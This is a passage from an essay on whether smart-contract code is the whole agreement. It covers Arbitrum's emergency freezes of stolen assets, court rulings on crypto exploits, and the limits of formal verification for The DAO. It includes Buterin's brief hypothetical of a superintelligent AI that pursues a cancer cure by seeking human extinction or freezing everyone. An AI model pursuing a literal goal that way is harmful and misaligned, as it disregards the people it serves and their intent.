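2. It sent a transaction in the thieves' name that moved the ether to an address ending in "DA0".
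3. It put the original Inbox contract back.

The notice dates the freeze to 11:26 pm New York time on 21 April. The correct date must be 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am New York time on the 21st. The council had told the public nothing beforehand. CryptoPotato reported that a monitoring service saw the transfer before the announcement and thought the thieves had burned the ether.

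The second intervention followed a theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October. Jeong, in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*, reports that the hackers exploited weaknesses in an engineer's laptop and in the system for approving transactions. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October, the council used the same method to move 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB to a holding address. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, values these assets at $30 million, less than half a percent of what Binance lost.

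The two thefts test the finality claim. Almost everyone agreed that the assets were stolen, but people still disagreed about whether the network should move them. The thefts don't test the contractual claim, that a smart contract's code is the whole agreement between its users, because the thieves broke into computers and approval systems, and no terms had offered strangers the money. Part of the Kelp theft looks a little like The DAO. According to the summary of Aave's report in Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*, Aave's contracts "worked exactly as designed" when the thieves borrowed against the tokens. But like someone who pawns a stolen watch, the thieves had no right to the loan, since they had obtained the collateral by fraud.

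### Critics and defenders of the council

NewsBTC described the April freeze as a governance body overriding the normal finality of funds on the chain. Some of the most careful criticism came from people who approved of the result. Robby Greenfield, replying to the council's notice, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that used this route into Arbitrum. The council used this ability to recover stolen money, but the contracts don't limit it to that purpose. Another commenter objected that the council had published no criteria for acting and had not disclosed whether outside authorities had a part in the decision. The council did say that law enforcement had given it information about the thieves' identity.

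Critics could also question whether this counted as an emergency under Arbitrum's constitution, whose main example is a critical vulnerability in the network itself. One delegate, who votes on behalf of other token holders, noted that the Kelp exploit was unrelated to any flaw in Arbitrum.

Green defended the decision in a post reproduced in Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026), saying that the council had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, practical, ethical and political sides. Nine of the twelve members voted in favour, the minimum needed to act. Bitcoinist takes this vote as a sign of how divided the council was, but it does not show that the other three members were opposed.

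Other defenders said that the council's powers had always been public. They also argued that a vote of the token holders would have come too late. The Bybit thieves had begun moving their ether within hours, and an ordinary vote on changing Arbitrum's core contracts takes about seven weeks. And the council had only frozen the ether, which left the token holders to decide who should get it.

The argument about speed seems right to me only for the freeze, and at least one council member made the same distinction.

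On 25 April, Aave and others asked for the ether in Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026). Several delegates wanted to shorten the 49-day timetable. The council member, writing as a delegate, strongly opposed using another emergency action for this, arguing that a slow recovery was not a security emergency. He suggested finding someone to lend the victims the ether in the meantime. Restricting emergency actions to security emergencies depended on the members' restraint, since nine of them had the technical means to release the ether that day.

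### The votes on releasing the assets

Delegates disagreed about who should benefit from the Kelp ether. Some wanted Arbitrum's own users repaid in full first, since Arbitrum had frozen the ether. Others replied that it had never belonged to Arbitrum and should help all rsETH holders equally.

On 1 May, Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, served a restraining notice on the Arbitrum DAO. Investigators had blamed North Korea for the theft, and his clients wanted the ether to go towards what North Korea owed them. A week later, a federal court in New York allowed the token holders to vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC, an American company in the Aave group. According to the amended proposal from Aave Labs, the company could not use the ether without the court's permission, and the court had not yet decided who should have it.

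L2BEAT's governance team voted in favour and denied that the court had compelled the DAO. The team was right in that delegates could have left the ether where it was, but the court had approved only one destination. The public process let outsiders check the details. One delegate noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the frozen balance, and another worked out that the difference would pay the network's fee.

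Binance asked for its assets on 5 November. It had promised to cover its customers' losses, so the money would refill its own reserves. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the quorum for such a vote as half of the ARB delegated for voting, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. The frozen ARB came to almost half of that minimum, so the freeze also kept a large block of votes away from the thieves.

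By 2 December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, above the 150 million quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), but voting was not due to close until 4 December. Even after approval, the assets would stay frozen for at least another 18 days. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* adds that a court in Abu Dhabi issued an injunction on 18 November that named the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets. Binance agreed to give up the assets if a court found that they belonged to someone else.

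Binance recovered some of its other assets without a vote. Jeong reports that BitGo returned $27.8 million in USD1, the digital dollar it issues. BitGo did this using a control in the token's contract that lets it move frozen tokens without the holder's consent.

### An elected council and a public fork

Unlike Ethereum's developers in 2016, the council had a rule made in advance about who could act and how many of them had to agree. ARB holders had elected its members and could replace them. This is a better basis for authority than a vote announced a day before the count, although many people who use Arbitrum hold no ARB.

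However, users had much less chance to refuse than in 2016. The council changed a contract that every Arbitrum node already followed, so there was no software update for anyone to decline. A user who objects to an emergency action can move to another network, but only afterwards, because the action takes effect immediately.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Outside researchers found the flaw in the 2016 soft fork because the developers had published the code before it took effect. Only the council and the contributors who prepared the Arbitrum transaction could check it beforehand. The transaction worked, but a mistake in a core contract could have put other users' money at risk. Still, the council could not easily have asked for public comment, because the thieves would have seen the request.

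The Arbitrum freeze was easier to correct than the 2016 fork. Investors began withdrawing ether from the refund contract on the day of the fork, and if the developers had listed an innocent person's account by mistake, they could not have recovered the withdrawn ether. On Arbitrum, the assets stayed at a known address while token holders and courts considered who owned them. An innocent owner would have lost the use of the money for weeks or months without warning, but could still have got it back.

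## What courts have made of exploits that follow the code

No court has ruled on whether the DAO attacker was entitled to the ether. The attacker never came forward to claim it, and the hard fork gave most investors their money back, so they had little reason to sue a person they could not name. The closest thing to an official decision about The DAO is the SEC's July 2017 report on whether DAO tokens were securities, a class of investment that American law generally requires issuers to register. The test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1946, is whether people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the managerial efforts of others.

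The SEC concluded that the tokens met this test because investors depended on Slock.it and the curators, and their votes gave them little real control. The holders were scattered and pseudonymous, and they could vote only on proposals the curators had approved. The SEC took no enforcement action and did not decide who owned the ether. Its finding is still weak evidence against the purists, since federal law applied to The DAO regardless of its code and terms.

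Courts have since dealt with other people who made money from programs that ran as written. The claim that "the code allowed it" combines four separate legal questions: what the parties agreed, whether the defendant deceived anyone, whether he had permission to use the system as he did, and who owned the assets. A defendant can win on one of these and lose on another.

### What the parties agreed

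The leading case on contracts made by programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and the trading firm B2C2 used a program to buy and sell there automatically. On 19 April 2017, the program sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin. That was roughly 10 bitcoin per ether, around 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

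Several programs contributed to this result. One of Quoine's programs copied prices from other exchanges and placed orders, which kept the platform supplied with offers. Quoine changed some passwords without updating that program, so it stopped working and the list of open orders ran short. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from that list. Maxime Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the list was too short to use. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers trading on borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

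Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the platform's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it.

No person on either side knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and so had no knowledge of its own. They looked instead at what Boonen knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he had realised that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. The evidence was that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in a thin market and had not foreseen Quoine's failures. The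 majority also thought that the two customers had been mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about a term of the sale. Quoine therefore had to pay damages for breaking its contract with B2C2.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades at the time. Such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once, so in his view Quoine could reverse the trades. This test works better for events that no programmer could foresee, but it makes automated trades less certain, because a court would judge them by knowledge that nobody had when they took place. The weakness of the majority's test is that it gives programmers a reason not to consider who might accept their fallback prices.

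B2C2 won, but the judges did not treat its program's execution of the sale as sufficient. If they had, they would have had no reason to examine what Boonen knew. B2C2 also had an ordinary written term in its favour that made filled orders irreversible.

A court may also have to decide what a term written in code means. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in *Smart legal contracts* (2021) that courts ask what the term would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. Expert witnesses would help the judge, much as a translator does with a contract in a foreign language. Under this approach, the code's meaning can differ from what the computer did when it ran the code. The Commission also advised parties to state whether the code or the English text prevails if the two conflict.

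The DAO had done that, since its website gave the code precedence. But a reasonable coder would also have read the comments in the split function, and would probably have concluded that the steps were in the wrong order. The attacker could reply that a careful coder would have noticed the nested calls. But even Slock.it's programmers had missed them, so this standard of reasonableness would be very demanding.

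The attacker would also have a weaker case than B2C2 on knowledge. Boonen wrote a general trading program with a fallback that he may never have expected to matter, whereas the attacker's contracts had no use except to make the repeated calls. A court applying the Singapore test would ask what the attacker knew when the relevant contract was made, and nobody knows whether the attacker had found the flaw before buying tokens. But a court might instead treat the split as a separate agreement, and by then the attacker clearly knew about the flaw.

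The attacker's best argument from *Quoine* is that the investors, like the two customers in that case, were mistaken only about how a system would behave. This conflicts with the attacker's contractual claim, which requires the code to be the whole agreement. If it is, a mistake about what the code does is a mistake about the terms, and the attacker knew of the investors' mistake.

### The Mango Markets case

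American prosecutors have mostly charged exploiters with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by deception using electronic communications. They must prove a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement important enough to affect the other side's decision. Two federal judges in Manhattan have acquitted exploiters because the evidence did not show one.

The first case concerned Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts. It had its own token, MNGO, and let users bet on the token's price through a contract called a perpetual future. Users could also borrow other people's cryptocurrency against the current value of their bets. Mondaq's *Reversals Of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties In Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* describes what Avraham Eisenberg did in October 2022:

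1. He opened two accounts and used them to take opposite sides of the same bet, so that one would gain if MNGO rose and the other if it fell.
2. He bought large quantities of MNGO on three other platforms, which pushed up its price and the value of the first account's bet.
3. He borrowed against that account.
4. He sold the MNGO, the price fell, and he borrowed against the second account.

He borrowed more than $100 million, nearly everything on the platform. The collateral was worth far less once the price fell, so he had no reason to repay. Four days later he announced on Twitter that he had used a "highly profitable trading strategy" made up of "legal open market actions". He returned about $67 million under a settlement that Mango's token holders voted for.

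A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted him of wire fraud. Prosecutors had argued that he misrepresented the value of his collateral and, by borrowing, implied that he would repay. The judge found too little evidence of a false statement. Mango's program lent automatically to any account that showed enough value, and the platform had no rules that forbade manipulation or required repayment. Eisenberg's bets did have the value the program assigned them, at the prices it was using.

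The judge overturned the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place. According to Mondaq, the judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO. But he had traded from Puerto Rico, and the only links to New York were one user of Mango and a technology supplier to one of the other platforms. A court elsewhere could in principle hear the charges, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that overturning a conviction for this reason does not rule out a second trial.

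Subramanian was reviewing his own trial, although another Mondaq article, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned On Appeal*, calls the decision an appeal. Because a jury had reached a fraud verdict, an appeals court could still restore it. The decision appears to have stood so far. Another judge in the same court relied on it in November 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's account of her ruling, *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), cites the decision without mentioning any reversal.

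### The 12-second trade

That later case concerned two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from traders on Ethereum in 12 seconds, the time the network takes to add a block.

Their victims used programs called sandwich bots. Transactions on Ethereum usually wait in a public queue, where a bot can look for someone about to buy a large amount of a token. The bot buys the token first, lets the other person's order push up the price, and then sells immediately. The other person pays more as a result. The bot's profit depends on the three transactions running in exactly that order, so its owner wants nobody to see or rearrange them beforehand.

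Validators, who replaced Ethereum's miners, publish the blocks. Most use MEV-Boost, software that lets specialists assemble the blocks for them. An intermediary called a relay withholds a block's contents until the validator has signed its header, a short summary of the block. The signature should stop the validator from changing the block, because signing two blocks for the same turn carries a penalty.

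According to the German news site BTC-ECHO, the brothers got round this arrangement by running their own validator and waiting for its turn to publish. They then placed eight lure transactions, which looked like large purchases of rarely traded tokens, in the public queue. Several bots prepared sandwiches around them. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* explains that the brothers' validator signed the header of the block containing these trades with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the block's contents without checking those fields. The network then checked them and rejected the block, which left the brothers free to publish one of their own.

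| Order | The bots' plan | The block the brothers published |
|---|---|---|
| First | The bot buys the token | The bot buys the token |
| Second | The lure buys more and raises the price | The brothers sell the same token at the raised price |
| Third | The bot sells at a profit | The bot is left with almost worthless tokens |

The brothers' validator lost its place in the network and paid a penalty of about one ether.

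At the trial in October 2025, prosecutor Ryan Nees called this a "high-speed bait-and-switch". Katherine Trefz, a lawyer for James, called it a legitimate strategy in a very competitive market, according to Raymond's *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*. The prosecution also claimed that the brothers had falsely presented themselves as an honest validator. The defence called this claim nonsensical, arguing that a validator is only code and code cannot pose as anything, according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*.

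A person can lie to a machine, for instance by feeding it a forged cheque. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a device that responds without any human involvement. The harder question in the New York case was whether the brothers had used their code to say anything false.

Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 after the jury could not agree. In their final note to her, the jurors said that several of them had lost sleep and half had broken down in tears, as IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports. One juror later said they had struggled to find the right legal standard. Prosecutors wanted to try the brothers again in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*, while the defence asked Clarke to acquit them.

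### Judge Clarke's acquittal

Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Although she had to take the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, she found no material misrepresentation in either act that prosecutors had called deceptive.

The first was the lures. DL News reports that James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, had argued that they promised no particular order of transactions. Clarke agreed that the lures made no promise to the bots, and observed that nobody who puts a transaction in the public queue would consent to a sandwich attack. The lure transactions did run on the ledger, less than a minute later. This part of the ruling is persuasive, because the bots' owners had guessed what a stranger would do and hoped to profit at the stranger's expense.

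The second act, the invalid signature, is a harder case. Signing a header looks like a promise to publish that block, and the brothers never intended to keep it. Clarke held that the government had not proved that a signature was such a promise. In her view, it could equally be a commitment either to propose the block or to pay the penalty. She added that the zeros had made no difference to the relay, which did not check those fields.

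Clarke's point about the zeros is technically right but easy to dispute. If a guard lets people in without reading their passes, a visitor with a forged pass has still tried to deceive him. A lawyer could argue that a false statement is material if it would influence a reasonable person in the guard's position, even if this guard was careless. But a program can be influenced only through the checks it contains. Clarke in effect judged the relay by its literal specification, not by what its developers had wanted it to check. A conviction might have been easier in an English court, because the Fraud Act requires a dishonest false representation but not that the representation made a difference.

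According to Toon's *Code is Law* (2026), Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She accepted that the brothers might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design but held that this was not fraud. Like Subramanian, she refused to treat other users' expectations as promises by the defendant. Toon reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, had worried that the "honest validator" theory would let the government write its own code of conduct for validators.

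The acquittal is final for these charges because, under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a hung jury. But Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

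### Why the acquittals do not make the code a contract

Toon's headline for the result is "Code is Law". Supporters of the slogan were understandably pleased, because in both cases a program had released money according to its rules and a judge refused to treat this as fraud.

Both judges decided that the government had not proved a lie, without holding that the code was the agreement between the parties. A person can take money wrongfully without lying, as a burglar does. Mondaq's article on the Mango case makes a similar point, that the wire fraud acquittal does not necessarily endorse "code is law". Subramanian's finding on manipulation goes further. The platforms' code accepted every trade Eisenberg made, so if the code were the agreement, the trades would have been legitimate for that reason alone. Eisenberg lost that argument, and he escaped the manipulation conviction only on venue,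 because of where he was when he traded.

The judges also stressed that there were no terms, so there is little basis for saying that everyone had promised to accept the code's results.

The DAO differs because it published terms. These would help the attacker on the question of agreement, but on a fraud charge they could help either side. Prosecutors could point out that the website described leaving with one's own share and warned of attacks, and could argue that anyone who called the split function was claiming a right to such a share. The SEC's finding that DAO tokens were securities under federal law would also help prosecutors a little, since Clarke noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against their conduct.

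Even so, the attacker would probably have had a good defence to wire fraud. The program read the token balance from its own records, and the attacker did not submit a false number or promise to call the function only once. The proposal titled "Lonely, so Lonely" hid a plan, but a hidden plan is not a false statement unless there is a duty to reveal it. After the two acquittals, a prosecutor who described the repeated calls as an implied lie would have to explain what the lie was and whom it was told to.

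### Whether the exploiter had permission

A person can break some computer crime laws by using a computer without authorisation, even if they deceive no one. One exploiter of smart contracts has gone to prison on that ground.

Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, attacked two cryptocurrency exchanges in July 2022. He fed false price data to the first, which paid him about $9 million in fees he had not earned. The second, Nirvana Finance, sold its own token through a contract designed to raise the price as people bought more. Ahmed borrowed about $10 million, found a way to buy a large amount at the low starting price, and then sold the tokens back at the higher price. He made about $3.6 million, which was nearly all Nirvana had. Nirvana offered him up to $600,000 to return the money, but he asked for $1.4 million. They did not agree, and Nirvana closed.

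Prosecutors first charged Ahmed with wire fraud and money laundering over the attack on the first exchange. In December 2023 he pleaded guilty to computer fraud over both that attack and the one on Nirvana, and in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The US Attorney's office in Manhattan called it the first conviction for hacking a smart contract. The Nirvana attack resembles the one on The DAO, since the contract sold tokens at a price that its code allowed but its designers had not intended. A contested trial might have gone differently, but Ahmed admitted guilt, so no court had to decide whether calling a public function in an unexpected way is unauthorised.

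In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court gave defendants who exploit code as written a possible defence. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his job. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because a person does so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them.

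The DAO attacker could therefore argue that the split function was open to any token holder whose vote had finished, whatever their reason for calling it. Prosecutors would answer that it was open to each holder only once, for one share. The program reset the holder's balance to zero to prevent a second withdrawal, and the attacker called the function again before the reset happened. The prosecutors' description of the exploit seems better, but it depends on the purpose of the reset. Someone who looked only at the code as it ran would say that the function was still open to the attacker.

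Somebody also has to give authorisation, and with The DAO it is unusually hard to say who could. A bank can decide who may use its computers, but neither Slock.it nor the curators controlled the split function, and the people who ran Ethereum's nodes had agreed only to follow the network's rules. The investors are the most plausible source of permission. If so, authorisation depends on what they had agreed to when they paid.

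### Who owned the assets

The most useful case for The DAO's investors may be *Kennison v Daire*, a 1986 High Court of Australia case about a cash machine. A man had closed his bank account but kept his card, and he used it to withdraw $200 from a machine that was temporarily disconnected from the bank's central computer. While offline, the machine would pay up to $200 to anyone with a card and the matching number, and could not check whether there was an account. The man argued that the bank had consented to the withdrawal because it had programmed the machine to allow it.

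The court upheld his conviction for larceny, the old name for theft. The judges thought it unreal to say that a bank consents to every payment its machine can be induced to make. They treated the machine's program as a means of handing over money and looked for consent in the bank's agreement with its customers. They thus directly rejected the idea that a program's owner allows whatever it executes. The conviction did not depend on misrepresentation, so a rule like Clarke's would not have helped the man.

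English criminal law takes a similar view of overpayments. Someone who receives money by another person's mistake and has a legal duty to return it can be guilty of theft if they dishonestly decide to keep it. Under these principles, it would matter little that The DAO's own program had sent the ether.

Ether has to count as property before anyone can own it or steal it. The judges in *Quoine* thought there was much to be said for treating cryptocurrency as property but did not need to decide. Courts in several countries have since accepted that it can be property, and in December 2025 the UK passed a statute confirming that a digital asset is not prevented from being property merely because it doesn't fit the traditional categories. The attacker would gain nothing by arguing that ether cannot be owned, because then the attacker could not own it either.

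American prosecutors have made less use of property law in these cases. Blockworks noted that prosecutors told the Peraire-Bueno jury that the brothers "stole" the money but did not charge them with theft. Toon lists a charge of conspiring to receive stolen property, which BTC-ECHO and IBTimes UK leave out. The brothers had a stronger claim to their gains than the DAO attacker did, because the bots' owners had chosen to buy those tokens and received them, though at a terrible price, while the DAO's investors were not trading with the attacker and got nothing in return for the ether.

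The attacker's best defence is again the published terms. The bank in *Kennison* had never told its customers that the machine's behaviour would determine what they were owed, while The DAO's website said something close to that about its code. The ether still belonged to the investors after it reached the child DAO, unless a court read those terms as giving it to anyone who could get the program to release it. In that case, the investors could have asked a civil court for its return without proving fraud or a break-in. After the hard fork, such a claim would mainly have concerned the attacker's coins on the old chain.

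## Why purpose cannot be fully written into code

One reply to the dispute is that The DAO was just badly written, and that the remedy is better programming. If Slock.it's programmers had cancelled the tokens before paying, the attacker would have left with only one share, and nobody would have needed a fork or a theory of what the investors had agreed to.

### What counts as a bug

An objection that Emin Gün Sirer posted on Hacking Distributed on the day of the attack is a problem for this reply. He doubted that The DAO could be said to have a bug when it had no specification apart from its code, and wrote that the attacker had simply read the fine print better than the developers.

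A program can only be badly written in relation to what somebody wanted it to do. People who claim that the code is the whole agreement therefore can't blame The DAO hack on badly written code, because for them the code is correct by definition. Anyone who does blame the hack on badly written code has accepted that the fund had a purpose outside its code.

Two days later, Buterin's *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) defined every theft or loss in a smart contract as a difference between implementation and intent. If the two were identical, he wrote, a supposed theft would really be a donation. His post lists the kinds of flaw that had cost Ethereum users money so far, and The DAO appears twice, once for reentrancy, the flaw the attacker used, and once for weaknesses in the incentives so subtle that people disagree about whether they are bugs. Better programming would have fixed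 the reentrancy flaw, but it does much less for the incentive weaknesses, because programmers can't fix a flaw until they agree that it is one.

Buterin thought that intent was too complex for anyone to write down completely. He took this idea from AI safety research, where researchers call it "complexity of value" because people care about so many things that any list of them leaves something out. He imagined asking a superintelligent AI to cure cancer. The AI concludes that human extinction would eliminate the last few cases, and if it is told not to kill anyone, it freezes everyone instead.

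The comparison fits some of The DAO's problems better than others. An attacker also searches for cases that a rule's author overlooked, and needs to find only one. But Slock.it could easily have written down the rule that each token counts once, which involves no deep truth about human values. The fairness of a last-minute vote by a large investor is much closer to what Buterin had in mind.

### What a proof can establish

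In formal verification, programmers write a specification in mathematical language and prove that the code meets it in every possible case, including cases nobody thought to test. *Specification is Law* (2022) describes the usual parts of a specification for a smart contract. A precondition must be true when someone calls a function, and a postcondition must be true when the function finishes. An invariant must be true from deployment onwards, whichever public functions people call. Given such a specification for a toy wallet, the verification tool solc-verify detected a reentrancy bug similar to The DAO's.

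An obvious property for The DAO is that no investor can move out more than their share:

ether moved out by an investor ≤ investor's tokens × ether in the fund / all tokens

where the figures on the right are those at the moment the investor leaves. In the earlier worked example, the attacker's share was 100 ether, and twenty nested calls moved 2,000. Nobody could have proved this property of the split function, and a programmer who tried would probably have found out why.

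Researchers have since written similar properties for simplified versions of the fund. *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* (2020) first requires that the fund always hold at least as much money as any owner's balance. A conventional specification would have needed a separate entry for each of The DAO's 19 functions, and more for the contracts it relied on, and someone would then have had to study how they all interacted. Reviewers in 2016 had missed the flaw while checking one function at a time. *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026) instead models the relevant parts of The DAO's faulty code in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, and proves that a sequence of repeated calls can leave the balances out of step with the deposits.

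Cost is one reason why programmers rarely proved their code correct in 2016. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work per line. At that rate, The DAO's 900 lines would have taken about two person-years. This is only a rough guide, because a smart contract is a different kind of program, but the work would have been a small expense for a fund of $150 million. Slock.it had not expected to be protecting nearly that much money.

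Checks that take less effort can also catch common mistakes. *Making Smart Contracts Smarter* presents Oyente, a tool that explores a program's possible paths using symbols in place of particular inputs. It flagged 8,833 of 19,336 Ethereum contracts as vulnerable and found The DAO's bug. A flag does not prove that anyone could steal money, but with so many contracts flagged, Slock.it's programmers were probably not unusually careless.

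Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Kleppmann expects AI to write most of them, since a small, trusted checker rejects any incorrect proof. Some Ethereum developers already write low-level code together with Lean proofs, according to an essay that ChainCatcher republished in translation in 2026.

A proof is still about a mathematical description of the program, which may differ from the program on the ledger. Cassez, Fuller and Antón Quiles proved contracts correct even when outside programs call back into them in arbitrary ways (*Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny*, 2022). But they wrote those contracts in a special language, Dafny, and had no tool to convert them into code that Ethereum runs. They considered the translation straightforward, so this gap may be small. Yoichi Hirai, a former EIP editor, raised the general problem in the announcement of a 2026 talk, *Your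 guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*. He recommends programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that people can compare the definitions in a proof with what they know.

### A fund that meets its specification and fails its investors

Suppose programmers build a new fund and prove that no investor can withdraw more than their share. A program can only recognise accounts, so "investor" has to mean an account. The fund pays each account only once but never cancels the tokens, so someone with 100 tokens can withdraw 100 ether, send the tokens to a second account and withdraw again. No account has received more than its share, yet the same tokens have paid out twice. The DAO's attacker also passed tokens between accounts to reuse them. The programmers therefore change the property they prove so that each token can pay out only once.

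A contract that never pays anybody also satisfies the new property, since nobody can take too much from it. The Parity wallets were in roughly this state after November 2017, when their owners could not withdraw anything. So the programmers add a second property, that every investor can withdraw their full share within thirty days.

Now suppose the fund has 10,000 tokens and 10,000 ether, and uses The DAO's voting rules. An investor with 1,200 tokens proposes that the fund pay 1,000 ether for advice from a company she secretly owns. The advice is worthless. The proposal needs a turnout of 2,334 tokens. Other holders cast 1,150 against it, she casts her 1,200 in favour, and it passes.

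| | Before the payment | After the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ether in the fund | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Value of her 1,200 tokens | 1,200 ether | 1,080 ether |
| Held by her company | 0 | 1,000 ether |
| Value of the other 8,800 tokens | 8,800 ether | 7,920 ether |

She has gained 880 ether at the other investors' expense. Both properties still hold, because everyone can withdraw an exact share of what is left and no token pays out twice.

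The programmers could forbid payments to token holders, but an honest contractor may own some tokens, and a dishonest one can use another account. They could require the work to be worth its price, but the program has no way to check that. Buterin wrote in his post that a large payment may be legitimate, because the members approved it in return for a valuable service, or somebody may have manipulated the vote. The DAO's designers had left such judgements to the curators.

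Published specifications can have gaps too. Requiring a fund to hold "at least as much as any owner's balance" is weak by itself. If 100 owners have 100 ether each, the fund can lose 9,900 of its 10,000 ether and still meet the requirement. The requirement becomes much stronger if the fund must also pay any owner who asks, because the next payment would leave nothing for the other 99 owners and break the requirement. *Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (2022) adds the property that an owner's balance may change only when the owner joins or withdraws everything. This helps to exclude the exploit, but it is too strict for The DAO because it would also exclude ordinary token trading, which The DAO allowed.

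So proof moves the gap from the code to the specification, as Kleppmann also argues. It makes the gap smaller too, because two properties in plain English are much easier to check than 900 lines of code. An investor who can't program might notice that neither property covers votes.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that mathematics can express most of what people care about, even love, so checking a system is often a matter of asking the right question. Buterin had held in 2016 that no theorem could prove fairness. But a mathematician can define a fair vote in several ways and prove that a contract meets one of the definitions. Somebody still has to choose the definition, and The DAO's investors had never done so.

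Buterin advised combining several partial protections, such as proofs of specific properties and waiting periods before large changes. ForkLog reports that he repeated this advice in February 2026 and described the goal of security as minimising the difference between what users intend and what a system does. According to MPost, he wanted users to express their intentions in several overlapping ways, including spending limits and confirmation prompts, and systems to act only when these agree. A withdrawal limit of 1% a day would have kept The DAO's loss on 17 June to about 120,000 ether, even if nobody had understood the flaw, but it would have slowed the white hats' rescue just as much.

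### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers argued about the same gap long before Ethereum. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) summarises Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but people can disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

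Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. They also haven't decided what they want in cases they have never imagined. Someone who bans vehicles with cars in mind may never have weighed children's enjoyment of toy cars against other visitors' peace and quiet.

Hart's second reason is a deeper objection to the "badly written" reply. That reply assumes the programmers had a complete intention and mistranslated it into code. This fairly describes the split function, but not everything in The DAO. Most investors had probably formed no view about last-minute votes, so there was no intention for a better programmer to translate.

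Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that some citizens wanted to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but hardly anybody would say the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose. He used "purpose" to mean a worthwhile goal that one can reasonably attribute to the rule, such as keeping visitors safe, whether or not the rule's author had it in mind.

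The exploit is more like the truck than the roller skates, because the code was perfectly clear. A call to a smart contract either succeeds or fails, which leaves no penumbra of borderline cases. The words of Hart's rule exclude a truck that its purpose would allow. The DAO's code had the opposite problem, since it allowed payments that its purpose excluded. Vagueness returns when people try to state the code's purpose, in words such as "share" and "valuable service".

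### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every possible situation. In the theory that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s, real contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they foresee takes time and money. Contract terms also can't usefully depend on facts that a court couldn't verify, such as whether an adviser tried hard. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), an essay on rules and social norms, draws a similar distinction between the letter of the law, which consists of expectations the parties have documented, and its spirit, which includes those they hold without writing them down.

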